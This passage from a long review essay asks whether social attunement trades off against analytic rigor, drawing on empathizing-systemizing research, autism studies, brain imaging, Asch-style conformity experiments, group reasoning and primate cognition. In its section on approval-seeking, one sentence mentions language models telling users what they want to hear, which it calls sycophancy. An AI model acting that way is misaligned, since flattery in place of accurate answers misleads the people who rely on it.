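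About 5 percent of the people in Wright and Skagerberg's sample scored more than one standard deviation above average on both questionnaires. If the scores were unrelated and followed a bell curve, about 2.5 percent would have done so.

### Why the difference between the scores predicts autistic traits

Greenberg and colleagues' most striking result is how well D predicted scores on the Autism Spectrum Quotient, a short questionnaire about autistic traits, among people without a diagnosis. Sex, age, education and other background facts explained 2.3 percent of the variance, and adding D raised this to about 44 percent. This does not by itself show that the balance between empathizing and systemizing is what matters, or that one comes at the expense of the other.

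But a difference can predict something well even when its two parts don't trade off. A shop's profit is its revenue minus its costs, and profit is a better predictor of whether the shop will close than revenue or costs alone. Yet shops with higher revenue usually have higher costs.

In the case of D, a negative correlation between the parts actually makes the prediction worse. If empathizing and systemizing scores have the same spread, then

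correlation of D with autistic traits = (s − e) / √(2(1 − r))

where s and e are the correlations of systemizing and empathizing with autistic traits, and r is their correlation with each other. Greenberg and colleagues report s = 0.41, e = −0.59 and r = −0.21, which gives 1.00/√2.42, or 0.64. Squaring this gives 41 percent of the variance, which matches the share that D added in their analysis. If r had been zero and the other two correlations had stayed the same, D would have explained 50 percent. So D predicts well because each part has its own link to autistic traits, in opposite directions.

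Greenberg and colleagues also entered the two scores separately, along with a questionnaire about sensitivity to sights, sounds and other sensations. Together with the background facts, these explained 45.9 percent of the variance, slightly more than the 44.5 percent for D and the sensory questionnaire. Knowing the difference therefore adds nothing to knowing the two scores. The figures are probably somewhat inflated, because people rated themselves on every questionnaire and, as Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge, the questionnaires may overlap in what they measure.

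### Is systemizing the same as analytic ability?

Even a clear trade-off between the two scores would be weak evidence about analytic rigor if the SQ measures something else. Most of it concerns interests and habits, and people's interest in timetables or machines may not match how well they reason. Nettle found that SQ scores correlated at 0.37 with openness and 0.30 with conscientiousness. EQ scores correlated at 0.75 with agreeableness, so strongly that Nettle treats the two as measures of the same trait. The negative correlations in the table may therefore partly show that some agreeable people aren't very interested in machines.

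Mathematics is a good test because it follows rules completely, and Baron-Cohen's theory implies that systemizers should be good at it. An early experiment by Morsanyi and colleagues found no relation between systemizing and mathematics scores among 93 women, though a second experiment with 125 adults linked systemizing to mechanical reasoning. Escovar and colleagues, who describe both experiments, tested 112 children on calculation and applied problems. Systemizing correlated at 0.07 with calculation and 0.16 with applied problems. The second correlation was not quite significant, and systemizing was not a significant predictor once the researchers accounted for IQ and reading. Ghazy and colleagues also found no overall relation between systemizing and mathematics in students.

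Bressan (2018), in *Systemisers are better at maths*, reports the opposite. Among 151 adults, mostly students, systemizing correlated at 0.31 with scores on an arithmetic test from a standard intelligence scale, which included problems such as how many machines are needed to finish a job in half a day. The correlation remained after Bressan controlled for sex and field of study. Bressan argues that Morsanyi and colleagues tested basic school knowledge rather than problem solving, and that Escovar and colleagues' study may have been too small. The second objection is a little weak, since that study had 112 children, not many fewer than Bressan's 151 adults. In Bressan's data, systemizing was unrelated (−0.06) to scores on a verbal reasoning test, in which people explain what two things such as praise and punishment have in common. At best, then, the SQ is moderately related to some kinds of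 analytic ability and unrelated to others.

We can estimate the size of the trade-off using the figures most favorable to it. If empathizing correlates at −0.21 with systemizing, systemizing correlates at 0.31 with arithmetic, and empathizing and arithmetic have no other connection, then they should correlate at −0.21 × 0.31, or about −0.07. A person above the median in empathizing would then have about a 48 percent chance of being above the median in arithmetic.

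Escovar and colleagues found that children whose parents rated them as more empathic were worse at calculation (−0.22), even after the researchers allowed for IQ and reading. Empathy was unrelated to the children's performance on applied problems, which require more reasoning. The difference score D also correlated with calculation (0.22), but it added nothing once the researchers included empathy, so here too one half of the difference accounted for the correlation.

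One possible explanation, which Escovar and colleagues considered before their study, is that girls who are sensitive to others may be quicker to absorb the message that girls are bad at mathematics. If so, changing what adults teach them would remove the harm. But anxiety about mathematics didn't explain the result, and the pattern was different in adults. Ghazy and colleagues found that more empathic women were better at quick arithmetic (a correlation of 0.31) and perhaps at untimed calculation (0.23, just short of significance). More empathic men were worse at untimed calculation (−0.26) and no different at quick arithmetic. The study tested several correlations with about 70 people of each sex, so some of these results may be due to chance. In the whole sample, empathy wasn't significantly related to performance on either test.

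### Autism

People in this debate often cite autism as evidence that weak social understanding brings strong analytic ability. Szakal and Crespi (2026), in *Does the Extreme Male Brain Hypothesis of Autism Apply More to Females*, pooled 34 studies that used the EQ, the SQ or both. Autistic men scored 1.48 standard deviations lower than other men on the EQ and 0.32 higher on the SQ. Autistic women scored 1.87 lower than other women on the EQ and 0.68 higher on the SQ. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are much larger for empathizing than for systemizing.

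If people divided a fixed budget between the two drives, a loss on one side should bring an equal gain on the other. In Goldenfeld and colleagues' data, the autistic group scored about 24 points below the general average on the EQ but only about 9 points above it on the SQ. Goldenfeld and colleagues attribute the gap between the loss and the gain to a specific difficulty with empathizing. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that the fixed budget doesn't apply to the group in which the scores differ most.

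Szakal and Crespi also found that EQ and SQ scores were negatively related across studies of autistic people but positively related across studies of non-autistic people. They compared the averages of whole samples, so the result could come from differences between the samples. For example, some studies may have recruited people with more pronounced autistic traits, who would have lower EQ and higher SQ scores. A negative relation could also come from compensation. Wright and Skagerberg describe Baron-Cohen's suggestion that people who find it hard to empathize may learn to predict others by constructing rules about them, such as that a colleague who answers in one word is usually annoyed. On this account, difficulty with people leads to more systemizing, but a person could still be good at both.

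A person with a low EQ score may still care about others, because the questionnaire combines several kinds of empathy into one number. Goldenfeld and colleagues give examples of its statements about finding it hard to judge whether something is rude or polite, getting upset by suffering on the news, and enjoying caring for people. An autistic person might lose points on the first and earn full points on the other two. Greenberg and colleagues think the low scores mostly reflect difficulty with cognitive empathy. In *Extreme male brain theory of autism confirmed in large new study*, written for the general public, Baron-Cohen, Allison and Greenberg (2018) said their findings don't mean autistic people lack empathy. But affective empathy was also lower in *Empathy and Autism*, so the difference probably isn't confined to cognitive empathy.

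The two kinds of empathy also relate differently to systemizing. In *Reexamining empathy in autism*, non-autistic people with more emotional empathy had slightly lower systemizing scores. Cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others feel, had no linear relation to systemizing, but people with very high or very low cognitive empathy tended to systemize more than people in the middle. This was also true of autistic people.

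There is better evidence that autistic people have an advantage in some kinds of reasoning. They have outperformed non-autistic people with similar IQs on some tests of scientific reasoning, attention and spatial puzzles. In 2008, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues reported that autistic adults were more consistent when choosing between a sure sum and a gamble. Most people gamble more when the sure option is described as losing part of their money than when it is described as keeping the rest. The autistic participants showed less of this bias. Resisting it is close to analytic rigor as a disposition, since the wording gives no reason to change one's choice. But an advantage and a difficulty in the same group could have separate causes, and only a link between them would be evidence of a trade-off. Studies like these also tend to recruit people who can complete a long test. Greenberg and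 colleagues acknowledge that their online survey excluded autistic people who couldn't complete it, including many with intellectual disabilities.

In a brain-imaging experiment, *Is He Being Bad?*, autistic children judged both social and physical situations as accurately as non-autistic children did. Both groups found the physical judgments easier. With only about 25 children, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it doesn't show autistic children trading one skill for the other.

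The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argues that the difficulty is mutual. In what he calls the "double empathy problem", autistic and non-autistic people misread each other because their experiences and ways of expressing themselves differ. A non-autistic manager may mistake an autistic employee's flat voice for boredom, while the employee takes the manager's polite hint literally. The EQ would record only the employee's mistake. If Milton is right, part of the low score measures how unfamiliar the people around someone are, and there is no reason unfamiliarity should improve anyone's logic. His argument explains less well the difficulties that autistic people also have with each other, so it probably accounts for only some of the gap.

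### Brain scans of social and mechanical reasoning

Thinking about people and thinking about systems might compete within a person even if the traits don't trade off across people. The most direct evidence comes from *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains* (2012), for which Jack, Dawson and colleagues scanned 45 students with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

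The students read short stories and watched videos, each for 20 seconds, and then had 7 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question. In one social story, a girl called Sue takes candy against her mother's wishes, feels guilty and puts it back. The students had to say whether her mother knows. In one mechanical story, the driver of a moving snowmobile fires a flare straight up and then brakes. The students had to say whether the flare will land in front of the snowmobile, which it will, because it keeps the snowmobile's original forward speed. The social videos showed two people misunderstanding each other, and the mechanical ones demonstrated principles of physics. Between tasks, the students sometimes just looked at a red cross.

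These rest periods were essential because comparing two tasks directly can't show whether one suppresses activity in a brain area or merely uses the area less. Jack and colleagues found that the social tasks raised activity above its resting level in parts of the default mode network, a set of regions that are usually more active when people rest than when they work on difficult problems. The social tasks also lowered activity below its resting level in parts of the task-positive network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that are usually active during demanding tasks. The mechanical tasks had the opposite effect on both networks. The pattern held for both text and video.

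Jack and colleagues then looked at scans of 396 other people, who were resting and hadn't done the tasks. Even at rest, activity in the two networks tends to move in opposite directions. The map of where this opposition was strongest matched the map of where the tasks had produced it, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.91. These correlations compare locations in the brain, not people's abilities, so they don't show whether good social reasoners are poor at mechanics. But they suggest that the opposition isn't specific to the stories and videos used in the tasks.

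Participants answered 82 percent of the social questions correctly, compared with 68 percent of the mechanical ones, so difficulty alone could have explained the difference in activity. Jack and colleagues checked this by comparing the easier half of the mechanical questions with the harder half of the social ones. The difference in activity remained, and in the mechanical regions it was larger.

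From these results, Jack and colleagues conclude that physiology limits our ability to engage in both kinds of thinking at once. They suggest that this limit helps us treat people and objects differently. They also wonder whether it might explain conditions in which people are weak in one kind of thinking and strong in the other. Besides autism, they mention Williams syndrome, in which people tend to be very empathic but have trouble with spatial tasks, and a form of dementia in which some patients lose social skills and become more visually creative. These cases are suggestive, but many other conditions impair both kinds of thinking or neither. Jack and colleagues leave the question to further research.

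The students never tried to do both kinds of reasoning at once, so the experiment doesn't show that people reason worse when they do. To test that, researchers would need to give people a social and a mechanical problem together and count their mistakes. Almost any two demanding tasks interfere with each other, so they would also need to compare the result with how people do on two mechanical problems together. If the opposition between the networks matters, the mixed pair should be harder.

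Jack and colleagues do cite some behavioral experiments. Small and colleagues found that people who had just solved math problems gave less to a person in distress whose picture and story they had seen. Samson and colleagues found that people automatically kept track of what someone else could see or think, and that this interfered with an unrelated task. Both results fit momentary competition. But people who give less may understand the distress just as well, and neither experiment shows that a social task and an analytic task interfere with each other more than two tasks of the same kind do.

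The opposition between the networks isn't absolute either. When Jack and colleagues' students were answering the questions, the task-positive network was no longer suppressed, even if the question was social. Other researchers have found both networks active when people keep several facts about their friends in mind or plan for their own future. Jack and colleagues explain that these tasks require people to form a picture of a mind and then manipulate it. If so, the networks may compete mainly while people are taking in a situation, and much of social life involves more than that.

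Other imaging work suggests that the brain doesn't divide neatly into a social half and an analytic half. Yamakawa, Kanai and colleagues (2009), in *Social Distance Evaluation in Human Parietal Cortex*, found that judging how compatible people are and judging physical distances activate a common area in the parietal cortex. Barrett and Satpute (2013), in *Large-scale brain networks in affective and social neuroscience*, question the long-standing assumption that emotional, social and cognitive functions belong to separate regions or networks. Comparing thinking about minds with thinking about machines also doesn't separate empathy from logic, because thinking about minds takes logic too. To work out that Sue's mother doesn't know about the candy, a student has to reason carefully from what the mother saw.

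### Taking turns

Even if Jack and colleagues are right that nobody can fully engage both kinds of thinking at once, people could still be excellent at both, just as bilingual people are fluent in two languages although they speak only one at a time. Some people may also be better than others at both kinds of thinking, like the typists who are faster and more accurate than others. The positive correlation that Bryan and Mayer found between tests about people and tests about things is therefore compatible with strong competition between the two kinds of thinking at any given moment.

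The restriction does require people to switch between the two kinds of thinking. In its account of the experiment, Case Western Reserve University, where Jack works, gives the example of a chief executive who cuts costs without foreseeing the public outrage. While calculating the savings, the executive can't fully appreciate how the cuts will affect people, but can think about the staff at another time. According to the university, the resting brain cycles between the two networks, and healthy adults engage whichever one a task requires.

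An executive who never thinks about the staff may be able to understand them well but not use that ability. Such a person would do well on a test of inferring what others think and feel, because the test prompts them to think about people, but badly at work, where nothing does. The failure is then one of disposition, which a colleague could prevent by asking "How will they take this?" before the decision is final. Competition between the two kinds of thinking is harder to avoid when both must happen within seconds, as when a negotiator must calculate a price while watching the other side's reaction. Even then, two negotiators can split the work, with one calculating and the other watching.

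## Does the wish to fit in weaken judgment?

Conformity is the part of social attunement most likely to interfere with analytic rigor. A person who understands both people and facts can still give a wrong answer because everyone else in the room has given it. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied conformity with questions so easy that people almost never get them wrong when alone, yet many people do after hearing others answer wrongly. But on harder questions, people who defer to others can be more accurate than those who don't, and groups may reason better than any of their members.

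### Asch's line experiments

The psychologist Solomon Asch described the best-known experiments on conformity in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). He seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and showed them two cards, one with a single line and the other with three lines, one of which was the same length as the single line. The students took turns calling out which line matched, and did this 18 times with different cards. All but one of the students were secretly working with Asch, and in 12 of the rounds these students all gave the same wrong answer.

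*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports that the student sat second to last, so he heard almost everyone else answer before he did. In the first of the 12 rounds, the others matched a 3-inch line with one of 3¾ inches. Asch had told them not to look directly at the student or act surprised at his answers, so nobody argued with or mocked him.

People judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. The 123 students who faced a group gave its wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time, though about a quarter never did and a few did almost every time. Students went wrong 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, and adding more opponents made little difference. Some students still gave in when the lines differed by seven inches.

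These results also show considerable independence, since nearly two-thirds of the answers were correct. A review of 20 textbooks, described in the British magazine The Psychologist, found that 16 mentioned the 75 percent of students who went along with the group at least once, but none mentioned the 95 percent who defied it at least once. Conformity also varies with time and place. Bond and Smith's *Culture and conformity* collected 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s.

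### Who goes along?

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 students in Bern, Switzerland. Each student sat with five accomplices, who gave wrong answers in 6 of 10 rounds. The students went along with 33 percent of these answers, close to his figure. Franzen and Mader paid about half of the students an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer, and this small reward reduced the rate by about a quarter, to 25 percent.

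The accomplices also influenced political opinions. The share of students who said that trade unions should have more power was 72 percent when the accomplices all said so and 29 percent when they all said the opposite. Across five such questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points.

Franzen and Mader then tested whether intelligence and personality predicted how often a student went along with the group. Openness was the only statistically significant predictor, with more open students conforming less. The results are fairly weak evidence that intelligence and agreeableness don't matter, because the intelligence test had only six puzzles and the questionnaire measured agreeableness with only two questions. An earlier experiment by Kosloff and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader cite, found that agreeable people conformed more when 102 female students publicly rated how funny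 some unfunny cartoons were. Agreeable people may be more willing to be polite about a bad cartoon than to misreport the length of a line.

In a 1992 meta-analysis of research on who is easily influenced, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood found that less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent ones, and that people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with high or low self-esteem. They argue that to be influenced, a person must first take in a message and then yield to it. People with low self-esteem often have trouble taking it in, and people with high self-esteem tend not to yield.

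The correlation with intelligence fits a trade-off, since across the population, people who give way more easily tend to reason less well. But it doesn't show that giving way harms anyone's reasoning. Weaker reasoning could instead lead people to give way, because those who often make mistakes have good reason to listen to others.

### Approval and information

People conform to be accepted, which psychologists call normative influence, and to be correct, which they call informational influence. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew this distinction in 1955, and most theories of conformity rely on it, according to *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005). Deutsch and Gerard argued that both motives affect what people say in public, while the wish to be correct is the main influence on what they say in private. Someone who seeks approval can therefore agree with a group in public without changing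 their mind.

Asch's interviews with his students suggest that both motives contributed to conformity. Some students quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others suspected that the group members were "sheep" following the first person to answer, yet still went along. Their suspicion gave them a good reason to ignore the group, since seven people who copy an eighth add no information. So these students were probably not just trying to be correct. Conformity also fell when Asch let the student write his answers down while the others spoke aloud.

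Paying people for accuracy should also affect the two motives differently. It should make people less willing to say something false for approval when a question is easy, and more attentive to what others think when it is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people tried to identify men they had seen, after hearing two accomplices give wrong answers. The chance of a $20 prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson paid 391 people online for correct answers to trivia questions and showed them the most popular answer to each. Higher payments made people choose the popular answer more often. Franzen and Mader consider the research on payment inconclusive, and Baron and colleagues' sample was small, but one would expect these results if people have both motives.

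### Conformity in autistic people

If autistic people care less about approval, as some researchers believe, they should conform less and might therefore judge more accurately. In one study using Asch's method, autistic children conformed less than other children, but most evidence on adults shows no such difference. For example, *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults* reports that autistic adults were as likely as neurotypical adults to pick up someone else's preferences about whether to wait for a larger reward.

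*Social Conformity in Autism* (Lazzaro, Weidinger and colleagues, 2018) tested the memories of 22 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults. The participants studied a list of words and then tried to recognize them in a longer list. Later they retook the test, and for some words they had gotten right, the researchers first showed them wrong answers that supposedly came from four other participants. The autistic participants then got 66 percent of these words wrong and the non-autistic participants 59 percent, which was not a significant difference. When they saw no one else's answers, they got 30 and 24 percent wrong, presumably because they had forgotten the words or had guessed correctly the first time. The false answers therefore added about 36 percentage points of error in the autistic group and 35 in the non-autistic group.

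The researchers then told everyone that the answers had been random and gave the test a third time. With ordinary forgetting subtracted, about 10 of the 36 points remained in the autistic group and 15 of the 35 in the other group. Lazzaro and colleagues call the errors that disappeared public conformity and those that remained private conformity. But the participants had answered alone in cubicles, and someone who had trusted the others' answers would also stop using them after learning they were random. Many of the errors that disappeared may therefore have come from a wish to be correct.

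Trusting the others was reasonable too. The participants' own memories were right about 68 percent of the time. Suppose four other people have equally good memories and answer independently, and all four disagree with you. Either you are right and they are all wrong, or the reverse, and the odds in their favor are

(0.32 × 0.68⁴) / (0.68 × 0.32⁴) = (0.68/0.32)³ ≈ 9.6

That gives you about a 9 percent chance of being right. Someone who remembers a word unusually clearly should defer less, but the participants were stubborn by this standard, since they stuck to their own answers more than a third of the time. They made errors because the researchers had rigged the answers, and the participants could not have known this.

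In *Informational and Normative Influence on Conformity in Autism*, Kobayashi, Makino and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two motives by giving 30 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults two tasks. In one, people rated T-shirt designs, saw how others had supposedly rated them, and later rated them again. Since taste has no correct answer, the researchers assumed that any shift toward the others' ratings came mainly from a wish for acceptance. In the other task, people saw dozens of dots for half a second and estimated their number. They then saw what they believed was other people's average estimate and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy.

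Kobayashi and colleagues expected the autistic participants to conform less about T-shirts and equally about dots, but found that they conformed equally about T-shirts and less about dots. Nine of the 30 autistic participants never changed a single estimate of the dots, compared with one of the 30 non-autistic participants. Without those nine, the two groups conformed about equally on both tasks. The nine weren't better at estimating to begin with, so ignoring other people's estimates made them less accurate and left them with less money.

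In both groups, people who moved further toward the others' estimates made smaller errors. The correlation between conformity and error was −0.49 among autistic participants and −0.65 among the rest. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers had chosen the supposed estimates at random from within 20 dots of the true number. Asch's accomplices gave wrong answers in every round used to measure conformity, so deferring to them was bound to make people less accurate. Neither experiment shows how often deference helps in ordinary life, which depends on how reliable other people are.

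People who conformed more about T-shirts didn't conform significantly more about dots. Seeking approval and seeking information may therefore be separate tendencies, though groups of 30 are too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

### When deferring makes people more accurate

Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are. There are 10 ways to choose which three are right and 5 ways to choose which four, so the chance is

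10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

If five people who are each right 60 percent of the time write down their own answers and then adopt the majority's, each will be right 68 percent of the time. With 101 such people, the figure rises to about 98 percent.

The gain shrinks quickly when people copy one another before they vote. If one of the five repeats the first speaker's answer, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time. If two people repeat it, that answer gets three of the five votes, so the majority is right only when the first speaker is, which is 60 percent of the time. The group is then no more accurate than one person, although it may feel more confident because several people agree. Asch likewise wrote that a consensus is productive only if each person contributes independently.

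Independence doesn't help if people are more often wrong than right. If each of the five has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 32 percent of the time. People who share a misleading source of information can also make the same mistake, even if they never speak to each other.

Adopting other people's views can therefore help one person but harm the group. A committee member who hears two sensible colleagues agree might improve her own chances of being right by adopting their view. But if she does so before saying what she thinks, the others lose her evidence. Some of Asch's students came to believe that the majority was correct but still reported what they saw, because they felt obliged to. A group that wants to pool its members' judgments needs people to do this, even when they expect to be wrong.

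### Do perceptive people make groups smarter?

In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported that groups of socially perceptive people tended to reason well, which would be surprising if paying attention to others made people copy them. They gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, so the researchers calculated a general factor of "collective intelligence", a single score for what performance on the different tasks has in common.

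A group's collective intelligence correlated at 0.26 with its members' average score on the Eyes test of mind-reading, but at only 0.15 with their average intelligence. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking performed worse. Perhaps perceptive people notice when a quiet colleague has something to say, which would preserve the independent contributions that a majority judgment depends on.

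Other researchers have disputed these findings. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and reported in 2017 that individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. When they modeled two of the studies together, Eyes scores had no effect on the general factor. The Eyes test partly measures vocabulary, so it may predict group performance because verbally intelligent people do well on both the test and group tasks. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson questioned whether the general factor exists and argued that a few groups making little effort could create the appearance of one.

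A 2021 meta-analysis by Christoph Riedl and colleagues combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It supported both the general factor and the link with social perceptiveness, and found that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. Woolley co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent check. How much perceptive members help, if at all, is still uncertain. But a trade-off would require them to make a group worse, and even Bates and Gupta's results imply only that they make little difference.

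### Reasoning as argument

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber go further. They argued in 2011 that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. This argumentative theory would explain myside bias, since someone who wants to win an argument should look for reasons on their own side and can leave the other side's reasons to an opponent. The theory predicts that people will be careless about their own arguments, will be more careful about other people's, and will reason best when they discuss a question with someone who disagrees.

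The Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, illustrates the benefit of discussion. Four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, though nothing behind the 4 could break it.

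In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 percent of students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75 percent of groups of five or six. If each person has a 9 percent chance of solving it, a group of six has about a 43 percent chance (1 − 0.91⁶) of containing at least one solver, so discussion must have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone. A majority vote among five people with that same 9 percent chance would be right less than 1 percent of the time.

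In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested the prediction about carelessness. They had people solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, then showed them some of their own arguments as if someone else had written them. Among those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected the arguments. They were also more likely to reject their bad arguments than their good ones.

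These experiments show that people can reason better together, but they don't establish why reasoning evolved. An ability that evolved for another purpose, such as planning hunts, could also benefit from criticism. Discussion works best when someone can demonstrate that an answer is correct, as in a logic puzzle. On political questions, people who already agree often become more extreme after talking to each other, because nobody argues for the other side. Mercier and Sperber's theory also predicts this, so it implies that a group gains from argument only if its members are willing to disagree.

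### Which part of attunement costs accuracy?

The wish for approval is the clearest threat to that willingness. It leads people to say things they don't believe, as some of Asch's students did. It can have the same effect on an adviser whose income depends on being liked, or on a language model, where telling users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. Working out what others think doesn't have this effect by itself, though concern for others occasionally can. A few of Asch's students gave wrong answers to avoid spoiling his results, but he doesn't report that kinder students conformed more.

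People can also resist a group without caring less about others. When Asch gave the student one partner who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. The students generally felt warm and close to the partner, though they denied that he was the reason for their independence. Errors fell to 9 percent even when the partner chose a worse line than the majority chose. Although his answer couldn't have helped anyone see which line was correct, he showed that the group could be wrong, and the student no longer had to disagree alone.

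## What do other species show about social and non-social intelligence?

In tests of apes, monkeys and birds, social and non-social intelligence mostly go together or vary independently. If the two competed for room in the brain, animals with complicated social lives should tend to be worse at solving problems about objects. Many biologists expect the opposite, because they think social life made some animals intelligent. The best evidence of a trade-off comes from dogs, which give up on puzzles sooner than wolves, and from human children, who copy pointless actions that chimpanzees leave out.

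### Why some animals have large brains

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a large brain has to bring some benefit. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, also called the social brain hypothesis, large brains help animals deal with the rest of their group. A monkey in a large group, for example, has to keep track of who is allied with whom and which partners return favors. The main rival hypothesis is that large brains help animals find food. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) gives the example of spider monkeys, which eat fruit and have larger brains for their size than leaf-eating howler monkeys. Fruit is harder to find than leaves because a monkey has to locate the trees whose fruit is ripe at the time.

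The hypotheses predict different problem-solving skills. If social life favored large brains, social species should be especially good at reading others and learning from them. If diet favored large brains, species whose food is hard to find should be especially good at remembering places, judging amounts and using tools, however sociable they are. Either pressure could also have produced general intelligence, in which case social species would do well on physical problems too. Only a capacity limit implies that, among species with equally large brains, the better social reasoners will be worse at physical problems.

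Studies of brain size haven't settled the matter. Early comparisons linked larger groups in monkeys and apes to a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. In 2017, however, Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted primate brain size better than social life did. In *Why big brains?*, diet appeared in all the best-fitting models for primates, though two measures of sociality were also linked to whole-brain size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) found that both diet and sociality affect the evolution of primate brain size.

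Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure brains. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 analyses and found that sociality is consistently associated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet is associated with brain size relative to the body. These measures can rank animals very differently. An elephant's brain is far larger than a mouse's but makes up a smaller share of its body weight. Brain size is only an indirect sign of intelligence, so tests of what animals can do are better evidence.

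### Why related species are not independent evidence

Comparing species is harder than comparing people, because closely related species resemble each other for reasons that have nothing to do with the hypothesis. Consider four imaginary monkeys:

| Species | Brain (grams) | Typical group size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 102 | 18 |
| C | 60 | 5 |
| D | 58 | 7 |

The 0.98 correlation between brain and group size is weak support for the social hypothesis if some of the species share a recent ancestor. Suppose A and B split from a common ancestor only 2 million years ago, C and D did the same, and the two pairs separated 20 million years ago. A and B may have inherited large brains and large groups from the same ancestor. The correlation would then depend on one event in the distant past, and anything else that changed at that time, such as diet, could explain it equally well. Within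 each pair, the pattern is reversed, and the species with the larger groups has the smaller brain.

In 1985, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed analyzing the differences between relatives instead of the species themselves. Four species provide three differences: A minus B, C minus D, and the average of A and B minus the average of C and D. If traits drift at random, differences tend to grow with the square root of the time that the two lines have been evolving separately, so Felsenstein's method divides each difference by the square root of that time, counted along both lines. For A and B, the divisor is √(2 + 2) = 2, which gives −1 for brain size and +1 for group size. C and D give +1 and −1. For the two averages, each line counts as 18 million years plus 1 million for the uncertainty in the average, so the divisor is √38 and the results are about 6.8 and 2.1. The correlation, measured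 around zero because the order of subtraction is arbitrary, is

(6.8 × 2.1 − 1 − 1) / √((6.8² + 1 + 1)(2.1² + 1 + 1)) ≈ 0.70

A correlation of 0.70 from three data points could easily be due to chance. Newer methods don't require researchers to assume that traits drift at random. For example, Grabowski and colleagues used one that estimates the effects of adaptation and shared ancestry together.

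Most tests of animal intelligence compare no more than three species, which is too few for any such correction to help. Even if two skills were unrelated, in about half of all pairs one species would be better at the first skill and the other at the second, which can look like a trade-off.

### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose children too young to have learned to read or do written arithmetic. Ten tasks were physical, such as following a reward as the experimenter moved its hiding place, choosing the larger of two amounts, or telling from a rattle which cup held food. The other six were social, such as using a person's hints to find a reward or working out what someone was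 trying and failing to do. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Skill | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

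Herrmann and colleagues favor the cultural intelligence hypothesis over the view that humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, which should have put the children ahead on both kinds of task. According to this hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from others and communicating with them, and children use these skills to acquire everything else, including mathematics. On this view, people come to reason well about physical things through social skill, and a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the abilities that set humans apart.

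The contrast is less clear when the tasks are examined separately. About half of the children's social advantage comes from social learning, in which they had to solve a problem after watching someone else solve it. Without that task, children averaged about 69 percent on the social tasks and chimpanzees about 49 percent. The two tied on causality overall, but chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward (74 percent against 23), while children were better at the other three tasks, which required a judgment about causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be special in understanding hidden causes generally, including other people's thoughts.

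The apes may also have been at a disadvantage on the social tasks because a human experimenter tested all three species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same tasks, it made no significant difference whether the apes interacted with a human or with their own species. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects.

The children had more social skill than the chimpanzees and clearly no less physical skill. But human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes, and the extra tissue could have supported the extra skill. The comparison therefore can't rule out a capacity limit.

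Brain size doesn't predict scores on these tasks very well, though. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens, whose brains are far smaller, also performed about as well as great apes on both kinds of task, though the study included only eight hand-raised birds.

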